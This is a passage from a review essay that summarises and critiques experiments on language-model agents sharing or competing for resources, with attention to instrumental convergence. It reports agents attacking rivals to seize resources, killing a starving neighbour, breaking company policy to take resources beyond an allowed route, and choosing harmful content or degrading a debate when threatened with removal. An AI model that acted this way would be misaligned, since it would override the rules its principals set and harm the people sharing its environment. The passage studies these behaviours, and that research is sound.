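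The fall in survival was probably smaller than it looks. In the first 96 games, the survival rate was 0.55 even among groups with hidden neighbours, most of which collapsed. The measure must therefore count agents as survivors if nobody had conquered them when the biosphere ran out, even though the collapse then killed them. If collapsed games and other games left the same share of agents unconquered, about 39 per cent of agents survived both conquest and collapse without declarations (0.65 × 0.60) and 33 per cent with them (0.35 × 0.93). An agent's overall chance of survival may therefore have changed fairly little. On the same assumption, losses to collapse fell from 26 per cent of agents to about 2 per cent, while losses to conquest rose from 35 per cent to 65 per cent.

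The agents attacked others to take their resources 334 times in a 40-turn game. Twenty agents have at most 800 chances to attack in that time, and fewer as agents drop out, so they used more than 40 per cent of their chances. The prompt did not include an aggressive strategy, though the rules listed attacking as one of the agents' two kinds of decision. This is better evidence that language models will seize resources in a contest than that they will ruin a shared environment to win it.

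### Reputation and false declarations

Some agents also saw a record of how often each neighbour had done what it declared. Separately, some prompts told agents they were allowed to lie.

| | Biosphere left | Survival rate per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 26% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 40% |
| Record of honesty | 54% | 32% |
| Both | 61% | 47% |

The record raised the amount of biosphere left by about 15 percentage points. Collapse fell from 13 per cent of games to none, and every game with the record ended in coexistence. The number of attacks hardly changed, so a drop in attacks doesn't explain the gain in biosphere. Permission to lie raised attacks from between 312 and 321 a game to about 345, and also left more of the biosphere. The simple average of the four biosphere figures is 50 per cent, but the figure reported for all games with declarations is 42.3 per cent. The groups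 may have differed in size, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Bhandary and colleagues count a declaration as a lie if the agent's next move doesn't match it. By this measure, agents lied 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. Most of the mismatches were threats that agents didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations. The measure can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind, which is a serious weakness in a game where a target may arm itself or lose its industry before the next turn. The "honesty" record that agents saw may therefore have mainly measured how predictable their neighbours were.

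### Telling players how much is left

Until this point, none of the gpt-5-mini agents had known how many brown blocks remained, so they couldn't see the biosphere shrinking. They also believed they could rebuild it. The collapses in their games are therefore weak evidence that they were willing to destroy the environment.

In a final test, the researchers added a line to the prompt that stated the current number of brown blocks. They ran five games with the line and five without at each of two starting stocks. All the games that started with 2,000 blocks collapsed and all those that started with 10,000 ended in coexistence, whether or not the agents saw the number.

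In games that started with 10,000 blocks, agents that could see the number of blocks left 57 per cent of the biosphere intact, compared with 73 per cent for agents that could not. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that information about the biosphere reduced depletion. Over 40 turns, the informed groups used about 108 blocks a turn and the uninformed groups about 68. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents were less careful once they knew the stock was safe. If so, the agents judged correctly, because 10,000 blocks would have lasted 100 turns at the starting rate.

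The outcome of the games with 2,000 blocks is harder to excuse. Bhandary and colleagues say the limited stock largely determined it, but the agents could have converted their black industry. Attacks fell from 284 to 223 a game when agents knew how many blocks remained, so they did respond to the number, but not in a way that saved them. One possible reason is that the line they were given showed the current level without a trend, so an agent that read that 1,400 blocks remained couldn't tell from it whether they would last 5 turns or 50. GPT-4o-mini had received a forecast of when the danger would arrive. The agent in these games also thought it could make more blocks.

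The researchers produced the study around a five-day workshop in June 2026 and dated the paper four days after the workshop ended, which may explain some of its inconsistencies. The first 96 games covered each combination of settings only once, so the large contrasts are more trustworthy than differences of a few points between conditions.

### Misjudgement without a contest

If misjudgement can empty a shared stock, depletion should also occur in games without a winner. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested this with four households that share an energy reserve. The same model played all four in each experiment, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each household had to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the game. It could store energy, contribute to the reserve, draw from it or cut its own use. It couldn't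 attack or talk to the others, and it gained nothing from their losses.

The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. Together, the households needed 11 kWh from it each round. The researchers varied how fast the reserve regrew and measured the "reserve gap", the average proportion by which it fell short of the half-full level.

They also calculated how purely self-interested players would use the reserve, depending on how much weight those players gave the future. The table compares these players with the language models under scarcity.

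| Need compared with fastest regrowth | Gap, language models | Gap, selfish players with a discount factor of 0.95 | Gap, selfish players with a discount factor of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 20% higher | 0.39 to 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when regrowth could meet the households' needs but drained it when regrowth fell short. At the higher level of scarcity, the shortfall was only 1.83 kWh a round. Each household could have covered its share by giving up about 0.46 of the 10 kWh it used at night. Even purely selfish players would have found this worthwhile if they were patient, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion.

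Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the models behaved like impatient optimisers. This describes the outcome well but does not establish the cause, because a model that cares about later rounds but miscalculates how the reserve will respond would produce similar results to one that cares little about them. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, and it showed the current reserve and its expected inflow. The models therefore had more help than the gpt-5-mini agents, but they still failed.

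People make similar mistakes even without rivals. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. On average, they built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. The study attributes this to poor understanding of how the stock responds to fishing over time. If the experiment had involved several fleets, an observer might have blamed the same overfishing on competition.

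### When the same move fits both explanations

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) shows that the two causes can be hard to separate. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. When all four had equal rights, GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. When one agent was a "king" that moved last and could take everything left, the king took 96 per cent on average, and the pool collapsed after about one round.

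For example, suppose the other three agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 that round and the pool refills, so it earns 240 over 12 rounds. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 once and the game ends. The agents' task was to survive and maximise their payoff, so taking everything is a bad mistake. But it also puts the king ahead of the others by 25 to 5, whereas restraint keeps them level, so a king playing only to finish ahead might also take everything.

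Borah's results also show that one model's behavior may not generalize to another. With GPT-4o as the dominant agent, the pool survived all 12 rounds in all five runs. With GPT-5 in that role, it never did, although GPT-5 had preserved the pool in every run when the dominant agent could take no more than the others. Model size may also matter. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which repeats a test called GovSim in which models share a renewable resource, reports that large models could sustain cooperation unaided, while smaller ones failed unless the prompt included an ethical principle. Both sustainability-game studies used a single small model, so a stronger model might recognize the danger sooner or plan a conquest better.

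The models may also have recognized the game as a commons dilemma. Bertolotti and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini knew about such dilemmas and that nobody can tell how this affected its choices. They asked the model whether it recognized the game, but still regard the question as open. Recognition could explain some of the restraint in the games without strategies, but it can't easily explain why that restraint depended so much on having several turns of warning. Neither study tested a version with neutral names for the blocks and no mention of a biosphere, which would show how much of the restraint depended on the way the game was described.

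## Language models that share a fishery or a public good

In the sustainability game, players could build armies, so a language model that depleted the biosphere might have done so to win a war. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, agents can only harvest a shared stock and talk about it, which makes it easier to tell whether they understand how their harvesting affects the stock. Some of the GovSim researchers later replaced the stock with a common fund and let agents punish each other. Another group had models write their strategies as computer code.

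### Five fishers and one lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents, all played by the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out their choices simultaneously and shows everyone what each agent took, and the agents can then discuss it freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

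The largest sustainable catch is the most the group can take without reducing next month's stock. If the stock is h and the group takes x, the lake holds 2(h − x) a month later, so x can be at most h/2. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 tons each, and the remaining 50 tons double to refill the lake to 100.

The next table applies these rules to agents that try to catch the same amount every month.

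| Catch per agent | Stock, month 2 | Stock, month 3 | Stock, month 4 | Total per agent over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 tons |

A catch of 11 tons looks nearly harmless in the first month, but each missing ton means two fewer tons of fish in the lake by the next month. Agents that notice the decline can still save the fishery by cutting their catch to half of the remaining fish.

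Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each scenario, and counted how often the stock lasted all 12 months. It lasted in 53.3 per cent of GPT-4o's runs, the highest rate, followed by 46.7 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never made the stock last. Four of these emptied it in the first month of every run, so their agents collected 20 units each instead of the 120 they would have collected with restraint.

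That was not necessarily a mistake for each agent, though it looks like one. If four agents take 20 tons each, the fifth can't save the lake by leaving its own 20. The stock would recover only to 40 tons, and the others could take most of that. Even in a healthier lake, if an agent expects to get a fifth of the regrowth, leaving a ton of fish is worth at most 0.4 as much to it as catching that ton now. A self-interested agent has a reason to hold back only if its restraint affects what the others do.

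Piatti and colleagues therefore also asked the models to choose a harvest outside the game, and the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. A model's score on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long its groups survived. This correlation makes poor forecasting a more likely explanation for the collapses than greed, but it doesn't prove it, because more capable models tend to be better at most things.

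### Talk, a hint and a greedy newcomer

Without the monthly discussion, the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent. When they could talk, they usually agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. These agreements weren't binding, but everyone could see who had broken them. About 54 per cent of the messages were negotiation, about 45 per cent were information, and only about 1 per cent were excuses or punishment, so these groups relied on agreement much more than on threats.

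The researchers also tried universalization, the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total by 29 units.

The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which the program had calculated for them. The improvement could come from the moral question, the number or both. Asking the question without giving the number would separate the two effects. Either way, the result suggests that many of these agents would have preserved the stock if they had known how. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini usually preserved the biosphere in the sustainability game when it had a longer forecast.

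In another test, four GPT-4o agents played for three months before the researchers added a fifth, instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from eight runs in 15 (53.3 per cent) to five (33.3 per cent). A difference of three runs could be chance, although average survival time also fell, from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others persuaded it to take smaller ones.

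### The fishery with later models

The 2025 replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed the gap between large and small models, but it tested only the fishery. Piatti and colleagues had found that models did better there than in the other two scenarios. Agents in the fishery have to think only about fish, while those in the pasture have to think about both sheep and grass. The finding that large models can sustain cooperation unaided therefore comes from the easiest scenario, with three runs for each set-up.

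The replication also mixed models within a group, which Piatti and colleagues had not done. It put DeepSeek-V3, one of the best performers, and GPT-4o-mini, which did poorly, at the same lake in groups of five, split four to one or three to two. The stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it. If the agents can talk, a competent majority may therefore keep a single careless agent from ruining a commons by supplying the forecast it lacks.

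Evidence on the models of 2026 comes mainly from other games, and it is less encouraging. In the energy game by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, the three models failed to sustain their reserve under scarcity. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. These models may understand the game, since defection is the self-interested choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The result doesn't apply directly to a fishery, where agents meet every month and can respond to what others took.

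Rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for self-interested players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a theorem that any one of four mechanisms can make cooperation a stable outcome. It adds that a language model may still fail to recognise, select or carry out that outcome.

### Paying into a common fund

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason more carefully often cooperate worse, which suggests that poor forecasting is not the whole problem. The study used a public goods game, in which agents contribute to a shared fund instead of taking from a shared stock. Nothing in the game can run out, so it tests whether agents will make a sacrifice for the group, not whether they degrade an environment.

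Seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven in one group, an agent that contributes a token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 of a token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. So each agent does best by contributing nothing, although all of them do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

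Before contributing, agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or to take three away. Including the tokens set aside for sanctions, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts gave agents the rules but no goal.

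The researchers compared standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the table of their results, "free-riding" means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Standard | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
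| GPT-4o | Standard | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every standard model contributed more on average than any reasoning model. People in the experiment that inspired the study contributed 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama. But they punished more often than they rewarded, whereas Llama almost always rewarded.

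The results support Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. The title makes the stronger claim that reasoning corrupts. The tests of o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings count against that claim, because the model contributed more when it reasoned more. Its payoff still fell, apparently because its agents punished one another so much. By the game's formula, agents that contributed 12.6 tokens each would have earned about 47.5 if nobody had punished anyone. They earned 37, which is less than if nobody had contributed. The o1 models differ from the standard ones in both training and how long they reason, so comparing the two types can't show which difference made the o1 models free-ride.

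The 2025 paper *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* gives some reason to suspect the training. It found that initially cooperative language models became opportunistic after reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, and could then exploit even advanced commercial models. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, though largely on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A habit of finding whatever scores best could carry over to a game with tokens, but neither study tested this. The researchers who ran the public goods experiment suggest, in a post also titled *Corrupted by Reasoning*, training models explicitly in pro-social reasoning instead of assuming that cooperation will come with intelligence.

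### When the decent choice costs more

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, placed agents in repeated games with a strong moral context, where acting morally conflicted with earning more or surviving. No model behaved morally throughout. Agents were more likely to act immorally in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponent had behaved badly.

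GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had one of the two lowest. Yet GPT-4o-mini did poorly in the replication's fishery and, without a strategy, often exhausted the biosphere in the sustainability game. These games differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose. Still, the model that scores highest on morality can apparently be one of the more destructive, because preserving a lake's fish requires a correct estimate of how much fishing the lake can sustain as well as good intentions.

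### Strategies written as code

Querying a model for every move is slow and expensive, which keeps groups small. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy once and then turn the description into a program. The program plays the game without querying the model again, so a computer can run hundreds of them together. A developer can also read the program before using it.

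In the study's first version, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when agents put individual gain first. One possible reason is that newer models are better at following instructions, including instructions to be selfish. The revised version, for a workshop in May, doesn't repeat the comparison. It covers three current models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, so readers can use its figures to compare those models but not to judge whether models are getting worse over time.

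The researchers asked for strategies with one of two attitudes. "Collective" prompts used words such as altruistic or prosocial, and "Selfish" ones used words such as opportunistic or self-interested. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. In each of 20 rounds, a strategy either cooperates or defects, and it can see how many others cooperated last time but not which ones. There were three games:

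- In the public goods game, cooperators pay into a fund that doubles their contributions and shares them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute and nobody does otherwise.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator.

In the common-pool game, if all players cooperate, they take half of a full stock between them, and it recovers completely. If they all defect at once, the stock is permanently depleted. The stock shrinks towards zero under the game's growth formula if fewer than two-thirds of the players cooperate each round.

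Group size changes each player's incentive to defect. Suppose one player defects once, when the stock is full, while everyone else holds back. The defector gains 2 units immediately, then loses some over the following rounds because the stock is smaller. It loses about 0.7 units in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Defecting brings a net gain in both cases if nobody reacts, and in the large group the other players have less reason to notice the damage.

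Instructions clearly affected the outcome but didn't fully determine it. Welfare fell in every game as the share of Selfish strategies grew. In the common-pool game, groups of only Claude's or only GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size, but Gemini's achieved only half of the possible range of welfare with 64 players, even though every strategy came from a prompt to favour the group. When the researchers ran the strategies through every possible history of a short four-player game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated 33 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's. Many of those histories involve uncooperative opponents, so the figures don't show how often the strategies cooperated among themselves. They do suggest that Gemini's strategies cooperated too conditionally to do well in a large group.

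Even the word "collective" led all three models to produce common-pool strategies that were closer to the Selfish strategies than to those from the other Collective words.

### Users who copy what pays

People who use AI assistants can switch to whichever one gets them the best results. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's assistant plays at least four games. Each user then looks at one random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is

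1/(1 + exp(−(other user's payoff − own payoff))),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user whose peer did equally well copies half the time, and one facing the largest possible gap copies 73 per cent of the time. The pressure in any one generation is therefore mild, but it continues for 2,000 generations. A small rate of random change keeps every option available.

The next table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest.

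| Game | Players per group | Users with a Collective assistant | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish assistants took over in all three games. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23 per cent, almost exactly what a group gets if nobody contributes (24 per cent), so these groups hardly ever averted the disaster. In the common-pool game, welfare was 15 per cent, which means a player collected about 10 units over 20 rounds, out of a possible 42.

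Small groups did much better than large ones in the common-pool game. Willis and colleagues think this is because a group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective assistants by chance, which almost never happens in a group of 64. An all-Collective group earns so much that others copy its members, even if Collective assistants do worse than Selfish ones in mixed groups. The choice of model also helped, since 84 per cent of users in the small common-pool groups ended up with Gemini, whose Selfish strategies kept the stock fairly healthy when there were only four players. A population can therefore preserve a shared resource even when many of its agents have a selfish instruction.

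The researchers repeated the simulation with more games per generation and found little difference. Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective users, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes. The model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any way for assistants to talk, all of which could slow or prevent the slide. In GovSim, talking enabled the better models to agree on limits. Willis and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory that resembles their large groups, in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

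### Why the stock ran down

Agents in these studies harmed what they shared because they failed to foresee the damage, because someone had told them to put their own gain first, or because selfish strategies spread through the population. The three causes have different implications for the instrumental convergence thesis.

Depletion caused by misjudgement isn't evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents that emptied GovSim's lake in a month ended up with a sixth of the fish they could have had. They may well have wanted resources, but emptying the lake didn't help them get more. The stronger models' results in the fishery suggest that better forecasting would help agents preserve a shared resource, but the o1 models' free-riding indicates that an agent can understand a dilemma and still leave others to contribute.

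The greedy newcomer and the Selfish strategies are not evidence of instrumental convergence, because their instructions to maximise their own gain made resources part of the final goal. The o1 models are better evidence of a propensity to hold on to resources, because they kept most of their tokens even though their prompts gave them no goal. However, tokens were the only thing the game counted, so the models may have kept them because collecting tokens looked like the aim of the game.

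The selection result supports the thesis most, though for a different reason from Bostrom's. Users in the simulation start out wanting different behavior from their assistants, and in large groups most of them end up with assistants that take more. But the copying rule assumes that all users care about the payoff, and the researchers supplied the selfish strategies themselves. The simulation shows how competition can spread such strategies once they exist and users reward them. In this simulation, that spread depended heavily on how many players shared the stock.

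## What rivals change: language models tested with and without competitors

In the games so far, language models almost always shared their world with other players. When they took too much, the cause could have been rivalry, scarcity, the instructions or misjudgement. A model that also takes too much when it plays alone can't be doing it to beat anyone, so solo tests provide a baseline for tests with rivals.

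### Excess with nobody to beat

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, gave two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, four management tasks with no other agents. Each run lasted 100 steps, with ten runs per model, and the model could see the full history of its moves and rewards. The tasks were:

- to harvest a renewable stock of potatoes without large swings in the harvest
- to keep one bodily need close to a target level
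- to keep two such needs close to their targets
- to build up two stores, when each extra unit in a store is worth less than the one before

In the harvesting task, if the agent leaves x potatoes, the next step starts with (x + 1)^1.1 of them, up to a limit of 20. An agent that strips the stock every time gets 1 potato a step, while one that first lets the stock fill up can take 5 a step indefinitely. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o-mini tended to let the stock fill up and then take too little. At the end of one run, it was repeatedly harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes from a full stock, which averages 3 a step instead of the possible 5.

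Overharvesting therefore doesn't require a rival. GPT-4o-mini did poorly in the GovSim fishery, where it shared a lake with other agents, but it's unclear whether sharing the lake made it harvest more. The two games also differ in their growth rules and prompts, and *BioBlue* has no task with several agents that would allow a fair comparison.

Both models handled a single need well, but with two needs they sometimes pushed one far past its target. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o-mini kept raising its consumption of one resource, usually by five units at a time. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the level was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. For that step, it gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 in penalties.

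In the task with two stores, models also sometimes shifted to pursuing a single aim. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the same store at every step from 11 onwards. By the end, adding ten units to that store earned about 0.9 points, while adding them to the neglected store would have earned about 6.3. A hint that balance is rewarded improved performance in this task but did not eliminate the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples and logs instead of failure rates, and note that some runs went well from start to finish.

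They conclude that the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers, machines that maximise one quantity at the expense of everything else. But the run that reached 325 units better fits another of their explanations, that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own past moves. Supplies were unlimited, so an agent maximising consumption could have asked for a million units at once. GPT-4o-mini went from 310 to 315, 320 and 325, as if continuing a number series. Either way, the behaviour lost points and served no goal in the task, so it isn't evidence for instrumental convergence. It does show that a model may escalate during a contest for reasons unrelated to competition.

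### Taking what a task is short of

*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tests whether newer models working alone will break a rule to get what they need. Ten models were given seven office tasks in simulated computer systems. Three tasks involved resources, namely a budget, computing time and the funds in a ledger. The other four were mostly about keeping a job or a system running. Each task had an official way to finish and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. Every model faced every task under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 168 samples per model.

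Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 samples, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Four others, including the computing and ledger tasks, accounted for the remaining 13, so the agents did not take every resource they could have.

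Agents took the shortcut more often when the official route was blocked, by 15.7 percentage points. Explicit permission raised the rate by 6.2 points, and a vague policy by 4.8. Among agents with permission, the rate was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut didn't help with the task than when it did. Telling agents that the task was critical, or adding language about their existence, had no comparable effect.

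Agents with no competitors responded to whether a shortcut served the task, which is fairly good evidence for Goal Pursuit. But they showed little sign of seeking more than the task required. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team's budget. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. These results are only weak evidence against hoarding, because an agent has little use for a surplus in a short task.

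Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count actions, not motives, and say that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Their test still separates possible causes better than the other solo experiments do, because most of its comparisons change one condition at a time.

### Two agents and no food

In Masumori and Ikegami (2025), *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, language models act as agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still and 2 if it moves. It gains 50 units from a food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

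One simulation ran for 1,000 steps with plenty of food, which regrew, and a population limit of 60. Even so, GPT-4o agents attacked occasionally, though they shared often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and shared little. Masumori and Ikegami do not give attack rates for these conditions.

The scarcity test placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at most double that. One version of the test used the usual prompt, and another added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

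In a separate test without rivals, the researchers told a lone agent to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned it that stepping on the poison would kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared in the two-agent test, and in which it followed the order to cross the poison.

| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Followed the order to cross poison |
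|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, even when about to starve. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were peaceful. They also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the usual prompt, but their table shows it stopped under the "game" prompt.

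They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct, which a game would not trigger. An equally good explanation is that the model was continuing a story about a struggle for life in one case and a story about a friendly game in the other. The drop is also uncertain. The percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. If that sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time.

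The poison test is another reason to doubt that the models have a general survival instinct. If fear of death drove the attacks, the models that attacked should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o usually did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and still crossed the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to live. Obedience may partly explain these results, because only the poison test included an order. Even so, a model's willingness to kill a neighbour poorly predicted how it would act when it was alone and at risk of dying.

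The experiments also don't measure how much scarcity contributed. The well-fed agents lived in a large population and the starving ones in pairs, so the food supply and the number of neighbours changed together. Testing the same pairs next to a food source would have separated the effect of scarcity from that of population size.

### When only one can stay

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates between language models with debates that only one model could win. In each round, four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) read everyone's earlier answers before proposing their own. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with a single winner, in which the loser would receive no benefits and the organisers would remove it from the platform.

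Another language model rated every answer for exaggerated self-praise, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. The researchers combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score. They also measured accuracy on questions with a known answer and factuality on open-ended tasks. In a third version, a fair judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | One winner, loser removed | The same, with a fair judge |
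|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The competitive prompt raised the over-competition score more than fourfold on the two open-ended tasks, mainly through self-praise. The agents degraded the discussion they were supposed to contribute to, although they had no stock of resources to deplete. Factuality roughly halved on the essays and fell further on the research proposals. A fair judge reduced the bad conduct on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality, but accuracy on the factual questions fell again.

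Ordinary debate has just as many other agents as the competitive version, so it does not test how models behave without rivals. The competitive prompt added both an instruction to win and a threat of removal. Models might have behaved the same way if the prompt had named a winner without threatening anyone, or threatened any model whose work was poor without naming a winner. Debates between ten models had lower over-competition scores than debates between four on every task, although the larger group also included different models.

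*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that faced a threat of removal but had no rivals. The agent reads about a news event, chooses an internet meme and posts it to an online community. It earns "karma", a score based on users' votes. Some of the memes contain slurs, mock people's disabilities or religion, present invented claims as fact or advocate harm. In the survival condition, the agent can stay in the simulation only if it reaches a financial target.

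All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this condition. The average rose by 14.83 percentage points, from 43 to 58 per cent. Judging by several of the percentages, each model made only about 30 choices, so the figures for individual models are uncertain, but an increase in all ten is unlikely to be chance. A threat can therefore worsen a model's conduct even when it has no competitors.

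This result may be compatible with *Instrumental Choices*, even though language about an agent's existence made little difference there. Sakib and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the elimination rule rather than to the reward or threatening language. Under that rule, an agent must reach the target to continue, and the harmful meme may look like the best way to reach it. Similarly, blocking the official route made the shortcut necessary for finishing the office tasks. In both cases, models behaved worse when misconduct seemed useful, and dramatic wording mattered less.

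Another result counts against self-preservation as the explanation. When asked to advise a client instead of investing for themselves, three models recommended harmful memes even more often, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The models were apparently responding to the target, regardless of who would lose by missing it.

### Competing for customers and audiences

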